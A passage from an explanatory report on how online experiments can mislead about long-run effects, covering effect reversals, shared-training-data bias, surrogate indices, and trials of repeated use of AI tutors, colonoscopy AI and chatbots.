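An effect can also grow for a long time without changing sign. Pandora, an internet radio service, gave groups of listeners different amounts of audio advertising for 21 months. More ads reduced the time people spent listening and led some to buy a subscription. After a year, the effects could be more than twice as large as after two months. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) report in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that listeners were three times as sensitive to ads over the full test as a month-long test would have suggested.

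If the effect of ads on listening grows over time, it can reverse a decision even though it is negative throughout. Suppose that after a month, extra ads have raised revenue per hour of listening by 5% and reduced listening by 2%. Total revenue is then up 2.9% (1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029), so the ads look worthwhile. If the loss of listening grows to 6%, total revenue is 1.3% lower than without the extra ads (1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987).

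In a much longer test, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost free of ads since 2013, assigning them when they open an account. A group that goes without a change for a long time, so that the company can measure the change's lasting effect, is called a *holdout*. In 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 53,166 users, some with ads and some without, and offered them various sums to stop using Facebook for a month. They carried out a random 2% of people's choices to make the offers real.

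The median person wanted $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference well within the margin of error. The study would probably have detected a gap of $3.18 or more. Yet people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. The researchers suggest that ads may send people to other sites without making Facebook less valuable to them. Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research. The survey reached only active users, so it would have missed anyone who had already left because of the ads. The study shows that nine years of exposure need not change everything a platform might measure, but it doesn't refute the Google and Pandora findings, which concern clicks and listening.

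### How common reversals are

Most of the workshop's experts did not consider reversals a common problem. They expected a short test to show the correct direction of the long-term effect in most cases, and thought that published work exaggerates the danger because a reversal makes a better story. The exceptions they named were changes to quality signals, games that get more money from players and then lose them, and some price tests.

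Experiments at several companies suggest that a change's short-run effect usually has the same direction as its long-run effect. A Netflix study of 200 A/B tests found that in 95% of them, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2012 that they "could not find a single experiment" with a statistically significant result in one direction that later became significant in the other. Google also found that short-run effects usually have the right direction. In a Pinterest test, the effect of notification badges on daily users shrank but stayed positive, falling from a 7% increase soon after the test began to 2.5% later.

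This evidence is broader than a few striking cases. The pattern is also plausible, since many changes probably give people little reason to react against them later. A company that has only a two-week result and no reason to suspect a delayed reaction should expect the long-term effect to have the same sign.

However, the Netflix figure is weaker evidence about long-run behavior than it first appears. Some reversals take longer than two months. The decline in activity without Facebook's quality signals appeared between one month and two years in, and fewer notifications took up to a year to increase time on the site. The two-month total also includes the first two weeks, so the two-week and two-month results are more similar than results from separate periods would be.

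The 95% agreement between decisions at two weeks and two months may come largely from changes that nobody would launch at either date. Ten of Netflix's 200 tests gave conflicting decisions. If only 20 changes had looked worth launching after two weeks, all ten conflicts could have been among them, and half of the launches would have been mistakes. The 95% figure doesn't show whether this happened. At the same rate, a company running 10,000 tests a year would make 500 decisions that two months of data would have changed.

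Two estimates can also support the same decision but differ greatly in size. Pinterest's badges were worth launching at 7% and perhaps at 2.5%, but a forecast based on the early figure would have overstated the gain in daily users almost threefold. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that the experts mostly judged short tests by whether they led to the same decision, an easier standard to meet than accuracy. A company choosing between two beneficial changes needs to know how large each effect is. If one change keeps its full 3% effect and the other falls from 7% to 2.5%, a short test will correctly show that both help but rank them in the wrong order.

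Nobody knows the true rate of reversals either, because companies don't choose at random which tests to extend. They usually stop a test that shows clear harm. If YouTube had cancelled its demotion of tabloid-style videos after three weeks, nobody would have seen watch time recover. Early stopping therefore hides cases where an apparent loss would have become a gain, and makes reversals seem rarer than they are.

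Other choices have the opposite effect. Companies are more likely to extend a test if an expert suspects that the result will change, and more likely to publish the result if it does change. Teams also tend to stop routine tests early when the effect is very large, whether good or bad, so the long tests contain a disproportionate number of small effects. Small effects change sign more easily, whether through a real shift or by chance. Some companies keep long holdouts mainly for their most important changes, which may not resemble the thousands of minor ones.

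Sigerson and colleagues conclude that systematic public evidence on how effects develop remains scarce. A company could produce some by picking tests at random and running each for a year regardless of its early results. This would leave some people with a worse product for that year, sometimes because of changes that the company already has good reason to think are harmful.

### When both versions learn from the same data

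A long A/B test can still produce a wrong result if developers retrain both versions on clicks from both groups. The comparison is valid only if one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group, but with shared training data, each version's recommendations depend partly on what the other version showed people.

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) gives the example of a video site that ranks videos by predicting whether a person will finish each one and how long they will watch it. People tend to finish short videos but spend more time on long ones. The site tests a new formula that gives more weight to watching time, so the test group sees more long videos. Those views enter the shared data, and models retrained on that data make different predictions for everyone, including the control group.

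This can completely hide a feedback loop, as it would on the video site with the formula 10 + aθ from the discussion of retraining above. Suppose the current version has an influence of a = 0.5 and a new version promotes videos more strongly, with a = 1.1. The site gives the new version to 1% of users and trains a single prediction, θ, on everyone's viewing time. Because the other 99% still have the current version, the average influence is only 0.506, and θ settles at 10/(1 − 0.506), or about 20.2. The test group watches for about 32 minutes and the control group for about 20, so the test shows a constant gain of about 12 minutes, however long it runs. If the site then gives the new version to everyone, θ passes 200 within ten rounds of retraining and keeps growing.

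In Si's simulation, each test had 1.28 million users, and the new formula gave slightly less weight to finishing a video. With shared training data, the test's estimate of the change in the share of short videos was off by 1.8 percentage points on average. The standard error, calculated the usual way, was only 0.1 points, so the result would have looked very precise. Adding users would have shrunk the standard error without correcting the estimate. Freezing the models during the test reduced the average error only to 1.1 points.

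The obvious remedy, training each version only on data from its own users, cut the average error to 0.3 points but made the results vary much more from one test to the next. Si also simulated tests in which both groups had the same formula, so any significant difference was a false alarm. With separate data, 94% of these tests showed a significant difference in the share of short videos, instead of the intended 5%. Two models trained on different data become different by chance, and each model affects everyone in its group. The usual significance calculation misses this variation because it treats users as independent.

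Si proposes keeping all the data but weighting it. Suppose the groups are equal in size and long videos make up 60% of views in the test group and 40% in the control group. A record of a long video then has a 60% chance of coming from the test group. To train the test group's model, the site weights each long-video record by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each short-video record by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Long videos are half of the pooled records, so after weighting they count for 60%, as they would if everyone had the new formula. In practice, a separate model has to estimate the chance that a record came from the test group. The method had an average error of 0.2 points in the simulation, but its false-alarm rate for the share of short videos was still 45%.

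Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call errors from shared training data *symbiosis bias*. They distinguish the effect of an algorithm's past recommendations on its own later ones from the effect of a competing algorithm's recommendations. A test should include the first effect, because that loop will continue after launch, and exclude the second, because the competing algorithm will be gone.

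The bias often affects the competing algorithms unequally. An algorithm that recommends many new items produces data on which ones people like, and a competitor that explores less can use that data without taking the risk. In the worst simulated cases, sharing data exaggerated the rate at which people accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. The exaggeration usually shrank as the algorithm's share of users grew, because its competitor then produced less data for it to use.

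Brennan and colleagues compared three remedies. Separating the training data reduced the bias but left each algorithm with less data to learn from, which may hurt one more than the other. Dividing the items as well as the users reduced the bias most in their main comparison, but left each algorithm with fewer items to recommend. Assigning whole clusters of similar users to one version reduced the bias least and gave less precise results, but did not handicap either algorithm.

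Brennan and colleagues also looked for the bias in a real test on a large recommender system, in which countries making up 25% of the experiment received more recently published content. People in untreated countries with similar tastes also began to watch more recent content, and the increase was larger where tastes overlapped more. This would be expected if data from the treated countries had influenced recommendations elsewhere. They caution that they compared countries before and during the test and did not assign the overlap at random, so something else about similar countries might explain the pattern.

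Long holdouts can have the same problem. If a company withholds a feature from 1% of users but trains those users' recommendations on everyone's data, those users still receive some of the feature's indirect effects. The holdout then measures what happens when a few people lack the feature, which may differ from what would happen if nobody had it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The results of even a well-run test depend on what users have already experienced, as a study of the social network X illustrates. In 2023, users could choose between a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from accounts they follow, and an algorithmic one, which also adds posts from other accounts and reorders the posts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. The main analysis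 covers 4,965 people. Before the study, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed.

This created two experiments. The first compared people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The second compared people who switched the algorithm off with people who kept it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where positive numbers mean more engagement or a more conservative position.

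| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| All attitudes on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Following conservative political activists | +0.19 | −0.01 |

The effects of switching the algorithm on are all statistically significant, unlike those of switching it off. For the combined measure of attitudes, the estimate for switching off is precise enough to rule out a shift equal and opposite to the one from switching on. The changes in opinion were modest. For example, 25% of those who switched the algorithm on considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

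Gauthier and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to carried-over state. The algorithm showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some began to follow those accounts. If they later return to the chronological feed, they will still see those accounts' posts. To check this, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm with those of people who had not. The comparison included posts that the first group would have seen only after switching back. Like Google's post-period, it holds the current version constant, so a difference must come from earlier experience. The share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher among those who had switched. Few participants supplied this data, though, and the plausible range is about 3 to 15 points.

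The imbalance may also have arisen because people had chosen their own feeds before the study, whereas the researchers assigned the feeds during it. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average, and may have reacted differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the imbalance, but the researchers could not adjust for personality. They also did not switch the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people, so they inferred the persistence of the effects from two different groups.

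If the explanation is right, a company that tests an algorithm by removing it from longtime users may find no effect and wrongly conclude that the algorithm never had one. A study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no detectable change in political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people had followed before the switch may help explain this, although the platforms also differ in their content. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to a feed when they first join, as Facebook does for its ad-free group, and keep them on it for years.

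## Predicting long-run effects from short experiments

A company that makes thousands of changes a year can't test each one for years. It can instead measure a *surrogate*, an early outcome that predicts the later one it cares about. Cancer researchers, for example, measure whether tumors shrink because comparing survival would take too long.

### The surrogate index

One surrogate seldom captures everything that matters. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) shows how to combine several into a single prediction. The method uses two datasets. One comes from a short experiment, which records who received a treatment and what happened to them early on but ends before the long-run outcome. The other comes from past records, which include both early measurements and long-run outcomes but not who received the treatment.

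W stands for the treatment (1 for the new version, 0 for the old), S for the early measurements, Y for the long-run outcome, and X for traits known beforehand, such as age. P shows whether a person is in the experiment or the records. The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given". The method needs three assumptions.

- *Random assignment*: W ⫫ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) | X in the experiment, where S(0) and S(1) are the early results a person would have under the old and new versions, and likewise for Y. Among people with the same traits, chance alone decides who gets which version.
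- *Surrogacy*: W ⫫ Y | S, X in the experiment. Once we know a person's early measurements and traits, knowing which version they had doesn't help to predict the long-run outcome. The treatment must therefore affect Y only through S.
- *Comparability*: P ⫫ Y | S, X. People with the same early measurements and traits have the same distribution of long-run outcomes in the experiment as in the records.

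The *surrogate index* is the average long-run outcome in the records for people with given early measurements and traits:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The analyst calculates the index for everyone in the experiment. With simple random assignment, the estimated long-run effect is the average index in the treatment group minus the average in the control group. If the index is a linear formula, this difference is the sum of the estimated effects on the early measurements, each multiplied by its coefficient.

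Suppose a video site tests a new ranking for two weeks and wants to know how it will affect monthly viewing a year later. In the site's records, the best prediction of those monthly hours is

2 + 0.5 × (hours watched in two weeks) + 1.5 × (days visited in two weeks).

| | Old ranking | New ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours watched in two weeks | 6.0 | 6.8 | +0.8 |
| Days visited in two weeks | 5.0 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
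| Surrogate index (predicted monthly hours) | 12.50 | 12.75 | +0.25 |

The estimated effect is 0.5 × 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.1 = +0.25 hours a month, so the site would adopt the new ranking.

### The surrogate paradox

This calculation assumes that the ranking affects later viewing only through the two early measurements, so it sets the direct effect to zero. If the direct effect were instead −0.6 hours, perhaps because the new ranking promotes misleading headlines and people take months to lose trust in the site, the true long-run effect would be 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.35 hours. Every figure in the table would stay the same, so the index would still predict a gain. Comparability would fail too, because the records come only from the old ranking.

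Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves a surrogate but worsens the long-run outcome, or the reverse. Collecting data on more users would not reveal the error. Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets can't contradict the method's core assumptions, because neither dataset records both the treatment and the long-run outcome for the same person.

The paradox can also occur without any direct effect if hidden traits influence both early and late behavior, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. For example, people with plenty of free time watch a lot now and will watch a lot next year, so the coefficient of 0.5 in the records may mostly reflect differences in free time. If an extra hour caused by the ranking adds only 0.1 hours to later monthly viewing, the true effect is 0.1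 × 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.1 = −0.07 hours.

Adding surrogates can help. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online store that learned from informative advertisements that people who click tend to buy. A clickbait ad gets clicks without making anyone want the product, so an index based on clicks alone would overestimate the ad's effect on purchases. Visitors who came for the clickbait probably leave quickly, so adding time spent on the store's website should reduce the error.

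### Tests on job-training programs

Researchers can test the method by hiding the later results of a long experiment and trying to predict them. Athey and colleagues did this with GAIN, a California program from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. The Riverside experiment randomly assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the program raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

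The researchers built the index from the records of 13,725 people at three other sites, ignoring who had been in the program there. They then predicted the Riverside result from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. For comparison, they calculated the average effect on employment up to that point.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
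| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The simple average was nearly twice as large as that result because the program's effect was strongest early on. The index corrected for this. The prediction was slightly easier than it sounds, because those six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average.

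With only one quarter of data, the index was far too low, and its margin of error was too small to show this. The standard error was 0.3 points, so the usual 95% interval ran from about 0.5 to 1.7, far below the true value of 6.4. Such an interval accounts for random noise in the estimate but not for the chance that an assumption is false. Someone who had to decide in real time wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough.

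Because the researchers had the hidden data, they could also check the assumptions. With six quarters of surrogates, they found no clear violation of surrogacy for employment. Comparability failed, however, because the employment rate in Riverside was about 1.1 percentage points lower than among people elsewhere with the same early records and traits, more than chance would explain. The prediction was still accurate. But most of its precision, and even its sign, depends on the two assumptions. Without comparability, the effect could be anywhere from −7.6 to +19.4 points, and without surrogacy, anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4.

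The index did worse on Job Corps, a training program for disadvantaged young Americans. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, randomly split the program's randomized trial into two halves, which made the halves comparable by design. They hid the fourth-year results in one half and the treatment in the other. The trial showed that weekly earnings rose by $15.30 in the fourth year, but a standard index based on the second and third years predicted only $7.05.

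Hung and Chen blame ability, a hidden trait. Trainees earn less at first because they are in class, which is meant to raise their later earnings. But in the records, people with low early earnings often have low ability and continue to earn little, and the index can't distinguish them from trainees.

Their remedy uses two *proxies*, imperfect indicators of the hidden trait: whether a person had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language. The method uses the relationship between the proxies to separate the influence of ability from that of early earnings. Its estimate of $16.43 is close to the trial's result, but the 95% interval runs from about $1 to $32, which also includes the standard index's estimate. The method requires that the certificate not directly affect early earnings and that first language not directly affect later earnings, both of which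 seem doubtful. Like the standard index, it assumes that the program affects later earnings only through the surrogates.

A marketing application in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) was more encouraging. Once the first month of data was available, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. But choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone was not detectably better than the existing practice.

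### Why records can mislead

Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment shows how badly correlations in ordinary records can mislead. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the experiment's results with estimates based only on the 18 million listeners in the control group, some of whom happened to hear more ads than others.

| Effect of one more ad per hour | Experiment | Records, simple comparison | Records, adjusted for listeners' traits |
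|---|---|---|---|
| Listening time | −2.1% | −3.5% | −6.3% |
| Share with a paid subscription | +0.145 points | −0.097 points | −0.145 points |

The records gave the wrong sign for subscriptions. Adjusting for age, location and earlier listening made both estimates worse. One likely reason for the error in the listening-time estimate is that advertisers limit how often a person hears the same ad. Heavy listeners use up the available ads and then hear fewer per hour, so a low ad rate is a result of long listening as well as a cause of it.

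Goli and colleagues related ads directly to outcomes, so they did not test a surrogate index, which relates early outcomes to later ones. But an index built from records faces the same difficulty, because hidden differences between people can produce both the early and the late behavior. Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues brought together expect this kind of bias on online platforms. Two organizations that use such indices nevertheless reported that the indices usually led to the same launch decisions as the long-run results.

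### What platforms use in practice

The simplest surrogate is the short-run version of the target, which Sigerson and colleagues call an *autosurrogate*. A company interested in the effect on daily users over six months measures the effect on daily users in the first week, and may multiply it by a conversion factor. The average effect so far in the GAIN table is an autosurrogate, and it was far too high but had the right sign.

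The experts found autosurrogates hard to beat for guiding launch decisions. The early days often count toward the long-run total, and if the autosurrogate already leads to the right decision in most tests, a more elaborate index can add little. Managers also want to know why a number moved, which is hard to explain when a model combines dozens of measurements. Autosurrogates work less well for rare events such as travel bookings, for radically new products, and for changes that can raise revenue now but reduce use of the product. A one-week test also has no obvious equivalent of monthly active users.

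A company that has run enough long experiments can learn a surrogate from them instead of from records. For each past change, it compares the effect on early measurements with the effect on the long-run outcome. Random assignment balances hidden traits such as free time between the groups, so these traits matter much less, and the experts prefer experiments whenever there are enough of them. Estimating a separate coefficient for each surrogate from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as surrogates, and most companies have too few.

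Chance can still create a false relationship. Suppose that none of 100 past changes had any effect. In some tests, the group with the change will happen to get more than its share of enthusiastic users, who are more active in both the first week and the sixth month. In others, it will get less than its share. Early gains will then correlate with late gains across the 100 tests. One remedy is to split each test's users at random into two halves and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other. The chance imbalances in the two halves are independent, so the false relationship disappears.

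Researchers are still developing ways to learn from many past tests at once. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), a collaboration with the delivery company DoorDash, studies how to infer long-term effects from an "experiment reservoir".

A surrogate can also stop predicting long-run effects once teams try to improve it. One expert described a platform where activity on day 7 had predicted activity on day 60. A team could raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days. People would open the app, but they wouldn't have the reasons to return that had kept earlier day-7 users. The old correlation came from changes that made the product more useful, so it doesn't show what would happen after changes aimed at the measurement.

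Even without gaming, a surrogate learned from tests of notifications may be misleading for tests of ranking, because the two affect people in different ways. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that surrogates would be more credible if their designers specified why an effect changes over time. For instance, a novelty that wears off needs a different correction than a seasonal pattern. The users in a short test may also differ from the long-run users, because a one-week test includes many heavy users and misses anyone who doesn't visit that week.

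### Changes that stay in place

Job training ends, so its later effects can plausibly all pass through what participants have gained by then. A new ranking algorithm, however, stays in place and will still be affecting users in month ten, and measurements from week two can't capture the effects of that continued exposure. A permanent change therefore violates surrogacy by definition, however many early measurements the company collects.

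Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, show that when a treatment continues long term, the surrogate index instead estimates the effect of a treatment that stops when the company measures the surrogates. They propose modeling users as moving between *states*, such as active and inactive, and projecting those movements forward.

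Suppose each week 10% of a site's active users become inactive and 10% of its inactive users return. Half of the users are then active at any time. A new version lowers the share of active users who become inactive each week to 8%. After a one-week test, 51% of its users are active (0.92 × 50% + 0.10 × 50%), a gain of one percentage point. The table shows how this gain changes if the site keeps the new version, and what an index based on active users in week 1 predicts.

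| Week | Gain if the new version stays | Surrogate index's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 4 | 3.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 12 | 5.0 points | 0.1 points |
| 52 | 5.6 points | 0.0 points |

The index is based on records of the old version, where a temporary surplus of active users shrinks by a fifth each week. Under the new version, the share of active users instead climbs toward 0.10/(0.10 + 0.08), or 55.6%. The test measured both of the new version's rates in its first week, so a projection from those rates gets the whole second column right.

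With more states, the calculation uses a value function from reinforcement learning. For a version a that stays in place forever,

q(s, a) = E[y | s, a] + γ E[q(s′, a)],

where y is this week's outcome, s′ is next week's state and γ is the discount factor. The estimated effect is (1 − γ) times the average of q(s, 1) − q(s, 0) over users' starting states, which is a weighted average of the weekly gains. In the example, γ = 0.98 gives about 5.0 points.

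Besides random assignment, the projection relies on three conditions. The present state must contain everything relevant about the past (the *Markov property*). The rates of movement must stay the same, or change in a way that doesn't alter the projected difference between the versions. The experiment must include users in every relevant state under both versions.

Those conditions are hard to meet when people learn slowly. If users grow tired of the new version after three months, their fatigue has to be part of the state. But a one-week test has no data on users who have had the new version for three months, so the projection would carry the first week's rates forward and miss the later decline.

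Tran and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, from a simple model of a streaming service and a simulator of patients with sepsis. The method's estimates generally matched the true effects of permanent treatments, while the index from a short experiment did not. When they hid a state that strongly influenced the others, the estimates became severely biased and understated the effect.

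In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a method on real users of the messaging service WeChat. It also projects forward one period at a time, and it assumes that each period's measurements capture all the influence of earlier treatment. They used the early part of two long experiments, each with more than a million users, to predict the later part. On average, the method had 59.8% less bias than two baselines, one of which assumed that the early effect would stay constant. Two experiments on one platform are too few to show how often the method would miss a slow reaction.

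### Surrogates for AI assistants

Sigerson and colleagues note that chatbot developers may face the same problem when they adjust a model or its standing instructions. Suppose a developer makes an assistant's answers shorter and wants to use first-week ratings to predict how many people will still use it after six months. The developer first has to keep a few similar, earlier changes running for six months, each against a control group, and check whether the ratings predicted the results. Even a few such runs can expose a bad surrogate. If the ratings work for changes to answer length, that still wouldn't justify using them to judge a new memory feature, which affects later conversations in ways the earlier changes did not.

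A fresh-start test score is also a surrogate if developers use it to predict months of work. It can miss real differences, as it did with the versions of a small model that nearly tied from fresh starts but diverged in unbroken sessions. Developers can check this kind of surrogate fairly quickly, because an agent can work through 40 tasks in a row without waiting for people's habits to form. If the outcome depends on how people change as they use the assistant, the check has to last as long as those changes take.

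## Trials of people who use an AI assistant repeatedly

Even if a developer erases an assistant's memory between conversations, the user's skills, habits, moods and opinions carry over from one conversation to the next. Researchers have begun to measure how repeated use of an assistant affects these, mostly in trials that last a few weeks. A trial that compares people who use an assistant with people who don't can show a slow effect of that assistant. To show that two assistants diverge, researchers have to give them to different groups and compare the groups.

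### Better practice, worse exams

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues made both comparisons with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. They built two mathematics tutors on OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had extra instructions that gave the model the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and told it to give hints without revealing the answer. Each class got one of the tutors or, as a control, only books and notes.

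The experiment consisted of four 90-minute sessions in the fall of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced with whatever help their class had, and then everyone took an exam without help. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The table gives average scores from the team's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

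| Group | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%, so a school that looked only at practice would have approved both tutors. On the exam, students who had practiced with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, while GPT Tutor made no detectable difference. Asking the students wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the GPT Base students did not think they had learned less. The GPT Tutor students rated their exam performance higher than the control group rated theirs, although the two groups' scores were about the same.

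GPT Base solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time, but the researchers found no sign that a wrong method during practice lowered scores on the matching exam problem. They think students mostly copied the answers. Requests such as "What is the answer?" made up 31% of the first messages to GPT Base. GPT Tutor would check an answer but not supply one, so its students had to keep trying.

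The two tutors had different effects on unaided skill, but their practice scores also differed, with GPT Tutor far ahead. Those scores ranked the tutors in the right order but were misleading about whether GPT Base was better than no AI. That error appeared within a single session, so finding it required a test of unaided skill rather than a longer trial. The exams came right after practice, and the experiment doesn't show how much students remembered months later or whether losses on early topics made later ones harder.

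AI help can also improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment with 274 participants, reports learning gains of 17% for people given mathematics hints from ChatGPT and 1.85% for those given no help. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of disadvantaged students, reports a benefit from an AI mentor that asked students to reflect on their strategies and could not supply answers. It recommends longer follow-up.

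### Doctors who work without the software again

Skilled professionals may also lose practice when software does part of their job. Doctors performing a colonoscopy can now use AI that marks possible growths on the video. Trials of this software usually measure how many growths doctors find with it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues instead studied procedures done without it.

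The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study at four Polish centers that compared a three-month period before AI became routine with one after. Across both periods, 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI. The share in which they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

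Every doctor went through the two periods in the same order, so a change in the mix of patients, a seasonal pattern or a trend that had already begun could explain some or all of the drop. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period after the analysis adjusted for some differences. A more convincing study would give the software to a random half of the doctors and compare how well both halves do without it in the same months.

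Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway. They followed the doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

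| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results without AI had changed detectably. The margins of error make it unlikely that the odds of finding a polyp fell by more than 24% among the experienced doctors or 21% among the others. Both limits are smaller than the 31% drop in Poland.

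Both findings could still be correct, because the Polish doctors were using AI in some procedures during the months when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. If so, it could still persist at a hospital where the software is available only on some days, since doctors there would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

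The Norwegian trial also had no control group. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which may have concealed some loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues mention a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years, but ordinary learning could have hidden a loss there too.

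None of these studies compares one detection system with another. If the Polish result is right, it shows a gradual effect of working with AI, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between two products that find the same number of growths.

### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions significantly affected any of these outcomes.

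People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this is a correlation. Someone who becomes lonely after a breakup may start to chat more, so heavy use would be correlated with loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect. The trial gives no evidence that its versions diverged over four weeks. It also can't show how chatbots affect loneliness in general, because every condition involved one.

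Researchers can get closer to an answer by controlling whether people use AI at all. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users and blocked their access to more than 30 AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to lose access for 14 days and the other 319 for only one day. Most participants had used AI assistants mainly for work and other practical tasks.

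Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, a small effect. This group also reported more contact with other people, and the difference grew from day to day, so a trial of a day or two would have missed much of it. Some participants explained that they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked the AI. Mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

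The benefit of stopping was unrelated to how many minutes a day people had used AI, though it was larger for those who had held a ChatGPT account longer. If heavy use were the main cause of loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most, so this result fits the possibility that the correlation in the MIT and OpenAI trial partly reflects which people become heavy users. But Zhao and colleagues relied on people's own estimates of their use, and included only those who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

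Two weeks after access returned, the 14-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the other group. By then only 442 people were answering, 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the other, and uneven dropout can distort a comparison. The participants also knew which group they were in, and all had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Taking an assistant away also may not reverse the effect of adopting it, just as switching off X's algorithm did not reverse the effect of switching it on. The experiment is good evidence that a few weeks without AI can slightly change people's social lives, but it compared AI with no AI, so it can't be used to rank assistants.

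### Warm and cold versions of the same chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that chatbots can diverge in their effects on users. The researchers made five versions of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B by adding different amounts of a *steering vector* to its internal activations. The vector changes how strongly the model seeks a relationship with the user. The warmest version joked, described feelings and showed interest in the user's life, while the coldest was formal and distant.

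The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The table shows how much higher the warm versions scored than the cold ones on 0-to-100 scales.

| Measure | One conversation | About 20 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +11 | +4 |
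| Wish for AI companionship in future | +1.3 (not significant) | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | +0.9 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The first row comes entirely from the four-week group, whose members rated the chatbot after each conversation. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. At these rates, the gap would have closed after about 30 sessions, but the trial ended before then.

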